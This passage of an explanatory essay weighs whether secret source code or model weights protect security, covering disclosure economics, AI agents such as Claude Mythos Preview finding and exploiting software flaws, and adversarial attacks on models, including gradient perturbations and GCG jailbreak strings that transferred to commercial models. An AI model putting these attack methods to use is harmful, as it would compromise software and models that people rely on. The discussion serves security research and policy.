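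Vendors also have reasons not to fix flaws they know about. They may feel that a patch contradicts earlier claims that the product was secure, and some act only after publicity forces them to. Anderson and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Closed code makes this worse because nobody else can write the patch. Open code doesn't guarantee a patch either, since volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them.

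### A million rare flaws

In one of Anderson's examples, the attacker has the advantage even though both sides have the same access. A program has a million flaws, and each takes an average of a billion hours to find. The attacker needs only one, and with a million to choose from she will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, so the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is also about 0.1%.

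The condition X > (λ − 1) · T doesn't apply to this program, because its flaws are all equally rare and testing barely reduces the failure rate. If λ is 4, hiding the code from attackers raises their average search time from 1,000 hours to 4,000. To achieve the same increase by testing, defenders would have to remove three-quarters of the flaws, which would take about 1.4 billion hours. Opening the code of such a program would do more harm than good unless it brought some other benefit, such as faster patches or a redesign.

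Anderson calls this an extreme case. Real programs have some flaws that are easy to find, and removing those makes an attacker's job harder. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether finding and fixing flaws noticeably reduces the number that remain.

### Whether finding and disclosing flaws pays

Rescorla examined whether finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer for attackers to discover in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), and found only very weak evidence that it does. This matters for open code because "many eyes" can only help if finding and publishing flaws is useful.

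Suppose that a well-meaning researcher is the first person to discover a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a patch and a warning together. Many users are slow to install the patch, and attackers who have read the warning break into their machines. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which has probability p_r. In that case, the attacker and her associates exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public phase begins as before. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

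p_r · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks would do as much damage as public ones, the probability that a flaw will be rediscovered (p_r) has to be more than 50% for disclosure to be worthwhile. Rescorla thought that secret attacks would usually do much less damage, because they involve fewer attackers and large-scale use would soon attract attention.

To estimate p_r, he used a public database of flaws to see whether the rate of discovery fell as software aged. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. Combining all the years, and ignoring several biases that exaggerated the decline, he estimated that finding half of a program's flaws takes about 2.5 years at best. The data were also consistent with no decline at all, in which case the supply of flaws would be effectively endless and two people would hardly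 ever find the same one.

Even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, delay has some value, because people generally prefer a cost later to the same cost now. Economists express this preference as an annual discount rate. Rescorla calculated that, at a rate of 3%, an attacker's discovery would have to cost 12% more than a researcher's report for the report to be worthwhile.

Other researchers quickly challenged the idea that two people rarely find the same flaw. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that his experience suggested "very much the opposite", and Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. Ozment then counted cases in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Microsoft's security bulletins credited outside reporters with reporting 182 flaws between 2002 and 2004, and 14 of these flaws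 (7.69%) had at least two independent reporters. This probably undercounts rediscovery, since it covers only the time Microsoft spent working on each patch, usually less than three months.

Much larger studies have found similar rates. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 31,000 reports of flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind most of Google Chrome. In the versions that ordinary users run, a second person independently reported 9.27% of the Firefox flaws and 8.63% of the Chromium flaws. Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after a report, then tapered off slowly. The researchers conclude that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

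These rates show that rediscovery isn't negligible, but they don't overturn Rescorla's inequality by themselves. A probability of 7.69% is one in 13, so reporting would be worthwhile only if secret attacks did more than 12 times as much damage as public ones. The probability over a flaw's whole life must be higher than over a few months, though it is hard to say by how much. The security company Flashpoint cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that secretly held flaws last 6.9 years on average and that the chance of someone else finding one is about 5.7% a year. At that rate, someone else would find about a third of them within 6.9 years, and reporting would be worthwhile if secret attacks did more than about twice as much damage as public ones.

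Birger Toedtmann objected that Rescorla's reasoning left out large-scale automated attacks. A small group with a secret flaw and a program that spreads by itself could do enormous damage before anyone had a patch. Rescorla also noted that automatic patching would lower the cost of public attacks (C_pub) and make disclosure more attractive. Many programs, including most browsers, now update themselves, which makes that cost easier to reduce.

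Ozment also questioned whether the supply of flaws is endless. He traced each flaw in an early version of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, to the date the faulty code was added, which gave him more accurate ages than Rescorla had. Two statistical models that fitted the data implied that the supply was shrinking. A later study with more data also found a decline, though it was slower and started later. Ozment's *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* makes the broader criticism that such models assume discoveries are independent, although people use similar tools and look in similar places. The same objection applies to Anderson's theorem.

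Attackers search open code faster, so they are more likely to find a flaw that a researcher has kept to herself, which makes reporting it more worthwhile. A closed vendor, however, may be able to fix a flaw without announcing it by including the repair in a routine update. Rescorla thought this was generally impossible for open source, where anyone can compare the old and new code. He also mentioned persistent rumours that attackers already took apart binary patches to find what they fixed, so an unannounced fix may only delay them.

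### What an attacker learns from each attempt

The law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why secrecy helps some defenders but not others. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he contrasts two slogans, "no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships", and asks how disclosure can both improve and harm security. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a summary on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes a model with several factors, each of which may be high or low. One of them, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack.

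Secrecy is most useful when L is low, meaning that attackers learn little from each attempt. Someone whose phone the police are tapping learns nothing about the tap from making another call, so the police gain a great deal by keeping it secret. A submarine captain looking for a troopship may get only one chance before losing the trail. But someone attacking a widely sold program can install a copy on her own computer and fail ten thousand times without the vendor knowing. She learns something from each failure, and once she succeeds, the same attack may work on every other copy. Hiding the code of such software delays attackers but does little else. It may help much more when a program runs only on its owner's servers, because the owner can watch for repeated failures and block whoever is causing them.

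Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected that computer security and physical security are fundamentally different. He asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" A stolen chair leaves an empty space, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. This is a good reason to doubt that a server's owner will notice every attack. But the objection is compatible with an account like Swire's, in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), as long as the account also considers what the defender learns from each attempt.

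Owners can also want secrecy to help them beat competitors, and a follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates this motive from the wish to be secure. The two are easy to confuse in practice. An antitrust settlement required Microsoft to share technical information with its rivals but let it withhold anything whose disclosure might harm security. Anderson remarks drily that the company soon found that many more parts of its systems were relevant to security than anyone had thought.

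### More exposure now, better security later

*Increased Security Through Open Source*, by Jaap-Henk Hoepman and Bart Jacobs, makes the fullest case for publishing source code. It defines "security" only by the number and severity of a system's flaws, "exposure" as the likelihood of a successful attack, and "risk" as that likelihood combined with the damage an attack would do. Publishing a program adds no flaws, so its security stays the same at first, but its exposure rises because the existing flaws are easier to see. This matches the calculation above, in which an attacker's search time falls from 40,000 hours to 10,000 on the day of publication.

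Hoepman and Jacobs argue that opening code increases exposure only for a short period and that the later gains are larger. Users can find and repair flaws themselves and share the repairs. They can also remove parts of the program they don't need, add checks that stop common attacks while the program is running, or hire their own expert to examine it. Programmers take more care because sloppy public code damages their reputation. The article cites evidence that open-source developers release patches almost twice as fast as closed-source developers.

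They also doubt that owners can keep code closed for long. Source code for Diebold voting machines appeared on the internet, and researchers who studied it found serious security flaws. After part of the source code for Microsoft's Windows NT leaked, the first exploit based on it appeared within days. Leaks like these give attackers the code while most defenders still lack it, which is the worst case in the table. If the vendor has gone out of business or stopped supporting the product, nobody can repair the flaws.

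The argument that opening code helps defenders is weakest where it assumes that people who can read the code will read it. Hoepman and Jacobs acknowledge that many open projects fade after a brief burst of activity, while attackers "most surely will scrutinize the source". Anderson compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can gather their forces against one bank while the sheriff has to defend them all. Volunteers are unlikely to study Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government would.

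A popular browser can attract a lot of outside help. Outsiders filed 12,221 of the 25,358 Chromium reports that Atefi and colleagues collected, and they tended to find different types of flaws from Google's own staff. But Google pays for such reports, and few programs have as many users. In Firefox, outside researchers rarely reported flaws in the component that attackers exploited most often, although Atefi and colleagues knew of only 18 exploited flaws in total.

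The argument also depends on patches. Hoepman and Jacobs limit it to general-purpose computers and exclude embedded systems, which owners often can't easily update. Released model weights have a similar problem, since a developer can't patch every copy. Without patches, the exposure from publication continues, and the later gains may never reach existing users.

### What comparisons of real products can show

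If opening code clearly helped either attackers or defenders more, open and closed products should have noticeably different security records. *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) compared the published flaws of 17 software packages. In half of the comparisons, flaws were published more often for the open-source software, and in the rest there was no difference. The severity of the flaws didn't differ significantly between open and closed software.

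More frequent reports could mean that the open programs had more flaws, that more people were looking, that source code made the search faster, or that open projects announced flaws a closed vendor would have fixed quietly. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how many hours people spent searching, and public databases don't record that. The counts also leave out flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

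Schryen also found that for 14 of the 17 packages, the number of published flaws rose in a roughly straight line over time, or in several straight stretches. Under Anderson's formula, discoveries should slow as testing continues, with as many flaws found between hours 1,000 and 10,000 as in the next 90,000 hours. A steady rate could mean that the supply of undiscovered flaws hardly shrinks, as Rescorla argues, or that it shrinks while the number of people searching grows rapidly.

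Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks instead of reports. According to LinuxInsider, he found that flaws in open-source software were more likely to be exploited than flaws in closed software, that attacks on them spread sooner and reached more targets, and that attackers made more attempts. This is direct evidence that published code helps attackers once a flaw exists. But the comparison leaves out flaws that open review removed before anyone attacked them, and removing such flaws is the main benefit that supporters of openness claim.

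Open and closed products also differ in their users, their age and the skill of their programmers, and any of these differences could hide an effect of openness or be mistaken for one. Anderson suggested studying code that has split into an open and a closed version, since both would start with the same flaws. InterBase is a rough before-and-after version of that test, since its secret account was discovered only after its code was published, but it is only one flaw, with an unusually high λ.

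## Whether hiding code still protects it now that AI can find flaws

Premise 2 used to give open code some protection, because anyone could read a published program but few people had the skill and time to find a flaw in it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at attacking software that the company decided not to release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

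When a model supplies the skill, many more people can turn source code into attacks. Hiding the code helps only if the model does much worse without it, so the value of secrecy now depends on how AI changes the difficulty factor, λ.

### What Mythos Preview does with source code

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection. They start an agent, a language model with tools for reading files and running commands, and give it a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test the guess. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. They then assign each copy of the agent a different file, starting with the highest rated. A final copy reads the reports and filters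 out trivial flaws.

This is close to Finifter's manual review, which also involved writing an attack to confirm each suspicion, but a researcher can run this process on hundreds of files at once. It also finds flaws with rare triggers. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, divides each frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real video has only a few slices per frame, but if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536, one of them gets the reserved number and FFmpeg writes outside its allotted memory. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed this flaw for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

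The searches are cheap compared with expert labour. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Mythos Preview is also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview found many ways to corrupt the Linux kernel's memory, some of them triggered remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of those into a successful remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence.

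The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), a policy brief on publishing government code, reports that the model was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well. These tests confirm that the models can attack networks, but they don't measure how much access to source code helps.

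### How many of the findings are real

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, early access to Mythos Preview under its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity after a month. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

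Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) tracks the results, which now include findings by other Claude models. The May figures below for reports and patches come from a message in the Openwall (2026) archive.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
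| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, questioned the first such figures. Anthropic had announced that security contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but hadn't said how many false alarms the model raised before anyone selected those reports. Schneier and Lie cited research on similar models in which an AI that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible-sounding flaws in correct code.

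Anthropic has since published more figures, which are good but limited. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 valid, or 94.2%. But they had reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before triage, so the false-alarm rate among the rest could be much higher. "Valid" is also a broad category that includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix.

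Maintainers have been harder to convince than the firms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The security company VulnCheck counted 34 published reports, of which curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. Curl had therefore rejected 76% of the reports it had decided, though one project's rate may not be typical.

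Severity ratings show a similar gap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer may know that users can't reach the faulty code, a fact that an outsider reading the code can easily miss.

False alarms take up more of defenders' time than attackers'. A maintainer has to check every report, since any of them might be real. An attacker can tell an agent to keep only the attacks that work on her own copy of the program.

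### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day to open-source maintainers, who patched about three a day. In June, Schneier called the small number of patches weird and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic had said in May that few flaws were patched partly because maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and most of that time remained.

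By November, the 90 days had long passed for the 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Anthropic may have missed some repairs that projects didn't announce. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, so the count of 629 may also be too high.

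A shortage of people explains much of the delay. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. According to Anthropic, businesses using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Anderson's theorem assumes that programmers fix every flaw immediately, and AI makes that assumption less realistic for volunteer projects.

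The time available to fix flaws may also get shorter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027.

So far, few of these flaws have led to known attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. It takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number is hard to interpret because the catalogue covers published flaws, many of which have patches, and patching a flaw before attackers use it is meant to prevent attacks. The number is therefore weak evidence of what attackers with a similar model would find in unpatched code.

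### The same agents with and without the source

The experiments on human testers and older tools varied access and technique together. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) separated the two by using AI agents, which can attempt the same task twice without remembering the first attempt. The targets were 20 small network services, ten written in Python and ten in C, each with one main vulnerability that an attacker could reach from outside.

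In half of the 600 runs, the agents could read the source code and send requests to the running service. In the rest, they could only send requests. The runs used three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) in five arrangements, from a single agent to small teams. A run succeeded only if the agents named the right type of flaw and a checker that didn't use AI confirmed the attack.

Agents with the source succeeded in 67.0% of runs and agents without it in 32.7%. These rates can be used to estimate λ. If an agent has the same small chance of success, r, in every second of a run, its chance of still having failed after t seconds is about e^(−rt). A success rate of 67.0% means that rt is about 1.11, and 32.7% means that it is about 0.40. Dividing the first by the second gives a λ of about 2.8, a little below the range of 3 to 5 that Anderson cited for mature software. This estimate is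 rough because the calculation assumes that every service was equally difficult and every run equally long, which they weren't.

Extra attempts partly made up for not having the source code. Without the source, running three agents separately and keeping the best result raised the success rate by 20 percentage points over a single agent, compared with 6.7 points when the agents had the source. All 600 runs cost $40.88 in model fees, or about seven cents each, so needing three times as many attempts would add little to an attacker's costs.

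Real services differ from the ones tested in ways that could change the result. They are much larger, which gives an agent more to explore without the source code and more to read with it. Their owners can also block someone who keeps sending strange requests, which would make black-box attacks harder than in the experiment. The experiment also used older and weaker models than Mythos Preview.

### When the attacker has the binary

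David and Gervais didn't test any agents with only the binary, which is what an attacker has when she buys a closed-source program. Carlini and colleagues have Mythos Preview first reconstruct plausible source code from the binary. They then give it both versions and ask it to find vulnerabilities in the reconstruction and check them against the original. They say this worked on closed-source browsers and operating systems, but they give no success rate, and the flaws were still unpatched and secret when they wrote.

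Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) provide independent evidence in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*. They tested agents on 20 Windows components whose binaries contained 64 functions that could lead an attacker to a flaw. Standard coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, each found at least 49 of the 64, but none produced an attack that a debugger could confirm. A system that the researchers built for the task, with better tools for examining and running binaries, found all 64 and produced confirmed crashes for 67.5% of cases. Some of the skill in premise 2 has therefore moved from reading code to building the tools that agents use.

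Closed-source vendors can't rely on quiet repairs either. In tests reported in *CyberBinGym* (2026), three AI agents reverse-engineered real binary patches to learn what they fixed, a practice Rescorla knew only from rumours. The agents identified the underlying vulnerability 64 to 79 percentage points more often than they exploited it, so none can have exploited more than 36% of the vulnerabilities.

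These experiments used different programs and counted success differently, so comparing their success rates wouldn't show how much worse agents do with a binary than with source code. But they suggest that AI lowers λ for programs that customers install. Reconstructing code from a binary used to take a specialist a long time, and this was most of the extra work that closed code created for an attacker. When a program runs only on its owner's servers, attackers have no binary to work from. AI could even raise λ for these programs, because it speeds up reading code and may not speed up probing from outside as much.

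Some developers have to send out readable code because web browsers run JavaScript that arrives as text. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, tried to disguise such code from AI agents without changing what it does. In one example, the altered program removes certain characters from text, records them and puts them back. The text ends up unchanged, but Codex concluded that the program had made it safe and reported no flaw.

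Alterations of this kind reduced the number of vulnerabilities that four agents found across 40 applications by 52.0% to 60.7%. The altered programs passed all their tests but took 11% longer to run. This defence is security by obscurity in MITRE's sense, since an attacker who learns the tricks can tell her agent to look out for them. It also depends on her having no copy of the original code, which rules out any program that was ever open source.

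### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, had published its code for five years. On 14 April 2026, a week after Mythos Preview was announced, the company's chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, explained why it would stop in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. He wrote that finding a way into an application used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but that anyone can now point an AI at an open codebase and scan it systematically. He compared open code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault" and said that the company had to protect its customers' data.

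His main example was an AI that found a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel" and wrote working exploits within hours. This appears to combine two of Anthropic's cases. The 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD and lets an attacker crash a machine. The exploit that gave full control took several hours and targeted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a different system. Each case supports his point, though a little less dramatically.

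Pumfleet also complained that every AI security product his company looked at found different vulnerabilities, so the company couldn't rely on any single one to determine whether the code was safe. This is as good a reason to want outside reviewers, who would use other products, as it is to fear attackers who use them.

FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* objected that AI doesn't need source code to find flaws. It cited a model that reconstructed a 1986 program from printed machine code and found a subtle bug. The objection is strong for software that people install, but weaker for a service that a company runs on its own machines, because outsiders have no machine code to give a model.

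Cal.com's bigger problem is the code it has already published. Anyone with a copy can keep searching it, and the company still releases an open version for hobbyists, called Cal.diy. Pumfleet says the commercial version has diverged a great deal, with major rewrites of its login and data-handling systems. Attackers can't read those new parts, but wherever the two versions still share code, they can look for a flaw in the open version and try it on the commercial one.

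### NHS England and the Government Digital Service

In early May 2026, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, ordered staff in an internal note to remove public access to several hundred code repositories. It gave AI bug-finding as the reason. Kimmich and John, who oppose the decision, say that it came after NHS England received vulnerability reports through Project Glasswing, and that NHS England published no analysis of who might attack or how. More than 2,000 people signed a petition against the decision within days.

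The British government's general policy is that code written with public money should be open. On 14 May the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026), which tells departments to keep their code open. The guidance doesn't name NHS England, but it addresses the same argument.

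GDS accepts that source code helps attackers, but calls the effect modest. It says that AI may increase the effect, and thinks it matters most where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow. GDS gives no measurement, though, and the success rate in David and Gervais's experiment doubled with access, which isn't obviously modest. GDS relies more on the claim that a system's safety depends more on how well a team builds, configures and patches it than on whether outsiders can read the code.

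It also warns that closing a repository may come too late, since other people will often have copied it. Independent researchers had archived the affected NHS repositories by 17 May. The closure was only partial, and estimates of how many repositories NHS England had closed ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. In September, Kimmich and John were still urging people to watch for NHS England's response to the guidance, and a freedom of information request for its internal discussions was pending.

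The two sides disagree most sharply about teams that can't patch quickly. The case for NHS England's position is strongest for these teams, because an attacker who finds a flaw has longer to use it. GDS, however, requires every public system to have a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws and agreed deadlines for repairs. A team that falls short must get more staff or retire the system, and may not close the code instead. Only a team that already meets the standard can ask for an exception, which must be narrow, temporary and supported by a specific account of the likely attack.

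That rule stops managers from using secrecy to avoid paying for maintenance, which is a real risk. But hiring people or retiring a hospital system can take months, and the rule doesn't allow for keeping never-published code private in the meantime. A closure with a fixed end date and a repair plan would address much of GDS's concern about a "one-way door", where private code changes until republishing it is too much work.

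A project that closes its code also loses some outside help. Anthropic runs large-scale scans of open-source projects, and in October it started a service that lets their maintainers request a scan. Owners of closed code have to arrange their own search for flaws. That may be a small loss for a company with money and good tools, but a public body with a neglected program could lose the only people who were looking at its code.

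### How much time closure buys

Because λ is a ratio, how long secrecy delays an attacker depends on how long the search takes with the source code. Suppose λ is 2.8, an owner and an attacker start searching on the same day with the same AI, and a patch takes two weeks.

| Search time with the source | Patch ready | Attacker finds the flaw in open code | Attacker finds it in closed code |
|---|---|---|---|
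| 10 days | Day 24 | Day 10 | Day 28 |
| 1 day | Day 15 | Day 1 | About day 3 |

Closing the code cuts exposure from 14 days to none in the slower case, but only to about 12 days in the faster one. As AI gets faster, closing the code delays the attacker less, even if λ stays the same, and faster patching becomes more valuable. If the owner in the faster case could patch in a day, she would finish before the attacker did.

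The example also assumes that both sides have equally good models. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders better ones for a while. Kimmich and John argue that such an advantage is short-lived, citing AISI's estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four to five months. Schneier and Lie add that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, although finding a flaw is easier once someone has said where it is.

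Closing code works best when the code is new or thoroughly rewritten and runs only on its owner's servers, and when the owner watches for attacks, searches the code with a good model and fixes the flaws she finds within days. Cal.com's rewritten login system may fit that description. For installed software, the gain is probably smaller and depends on how well the attacker's tools handle binaries. Closing unchanged code that outsiders have already archived gives almost no protection against anyone who looks for a copy. If nobody will patch a system, closing its code only postpones the attack, so GDS's advice to retire the system makes more sense.

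## How a model's gradients and weights make attacks easier

An attacker who has an AI model's weights uses them mainly to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change an input to get the desired output. For a simple model, anyone can work out on paper how much this helps, so premise 1 has a firmer basis here than for software. For large language models, the advantage is harder to find, and in several recent studies, attacks worked better without the gradient than with it.

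### A thousand small changes

Suppose a model labels pictures as cats or dogs. Its input is 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, each the brightness of one point. The model multiplies each number by a weight, which is either 0.05 or −0.05, and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. An attacker has a cat picture whose total is 0.6. She wants the model to call it a dog, but she can change each brightness by at most 0.02 without a person noticing.

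For this model, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, so she knows to darken every point with a positive weight and brighten every point with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, so all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.4. The model now classifies the image as "dog".

Someone who can't see the weights might brighten or darken each point at random. About half of her changes would raise the score and half would lower it, so they would nearly cancel out, leaving a typical shift of about 0.03 (0.001 × √1000). To get the score below zero, she would need to guess right for more than 800 of the 1,000 points, which in practice never happens.

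*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny changes can fool image classifiers. If a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its gradient shifts the score by ε · m · n. The shift from random changes of the same size grows only with √n. Knowing the gradient therefore makes the shift about √n times larger, which is 32 times for 1,000 inputs and 388 times for the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high.

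"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested a one-step gradient attack on images of handwritten digits. The attack changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits readable. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts an assumption behind Goodfellow's explanation. One large step can therefore fail, so attackers usually take many small steps instead, recalculating the gradient after each one.

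### Guessing the gradient from outside

An attacker with only black-box access can use queries as a partial substitute for the gradient. If the cat-and-dog model displays its score, she can record the score for the original picture, brighten one point slightly, query the model again, and calculate that point's weight from the difference. Doing this for every point takes 1,001 queries, while someone with the weights needs only one calculation. The colour picture would take 150,529 queries, or about 42 hours at one per second, and the model's owner may notice so many nearly identical pictures.

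Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many points at once and keeping the changes that move the score in the right direction. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient ways of estimating a gradient that white-box access would provide precisely. The attack is even harder if the attacker sees only the model's answer and not the score, because most small changes leave the answer at "cat" and she can't tell when she is close.

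She can also work out attacks on a model of her own and transfer them to the target. This can succeed because models with different designs and training data often make the same mistakes, but attacks don't always transfer well. Goodfellow and his colleagues trained a second network to resist attacks, and attacks worked out on the first network fooled it only 19.6% of the time, while attacks worked out on the second fooled the first 40.9% of the time.

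Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, measured how well these substitutes work. They attacked image classifiers with more than a dozen black-box methods, using 5,000 photographs and changing each colour value by at most 4/255. Keeping its internals secret gave an ordinary classifier almost no protection. The best transfer attack fooled it on 90% of the photographs, and two methods that combine transfer with queries fooled it on 90% and 81%.

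Secrecy mattered much more when developers had trained the classifier to resist attacks. The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded against two such classifiers, a fairly simple one (ResNet50) and one of the most robust available (Swin-L).

| Attack | What the attacker uses | ResNet50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The target's weights | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square | Queries to the target | 16.1% | 8.7% |
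| TREMBA | Queries and other models | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Queries and other models | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| LGV | Another model only | 2.9% | 1.0% |

White-box access roughly tripled the attacker's success on both. But the other models in these tests had not been trained to resist attacks. When Djilani and colleagues added robust models to the set BASES uses, its success against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, nearly half the white-box rate. One of the added models was a smaller relative of Swin-L from the same research team. So a secret model is easier to attack if anyone, including its developer, has published a similar one.

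Using robust models against the ordinary classifier cut BASES's success from 81% to 18%. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the developer trained the target, which is outside-the-box information, though she can also try both kinds of model.

### Why text is harder to attack than pictures

An attacker can make a pixel 2% brighter but can't change a word by such a small amount. A language model first turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can calculate how to adjust those numbers. The adjusted list usually doesn't match any word, so the attacker has to use a real word whose numbers are close, and its effect on the output may be quite different.

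The gradient is still a useful rough guide to which words are worth trying, but the attacker has to try them. This takes far more computation than the single calculation needed to attack the cat-and-dog model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best-known method, GCG, runs the target model 256,000 times (512 times in each of 500 steps) to find a string of just 20 words or word parts.

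The attacks that GCG finds look like gibberish to a person. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage for testers, because a person or a black-box search would be very unlikely to find the same failures. Some of these strings, which researchers developed on models with public weights, also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading commercial models at the time.

A model's activations are numbers, so a tester with the weights can change them directly instead of searching for words that make an attack work. An attacker who can only send text can't do this, and some of the changes may not correspond to any possible text, so withstanding them is a demanding test for a defender. Casper and colleagues cite work in which image models that withstood attacks on their activations also withstood attacks on their inputs.

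### Defences that only hid the gradient

A developer can make a model safer by removing a weakness or by making the gradient useless for finding it. The two can look the same to someone testing without access to the model's internals, or with a weak test.

Suppose the owner of the cat-and-dog model adds a filter that rounds every brightness to the nearest tenth. A very small change to an input now usually has no effect on the score, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack stops at its first step. But the weights are the same, and a change of 0.02 still pushes many points over a rounding boundary.

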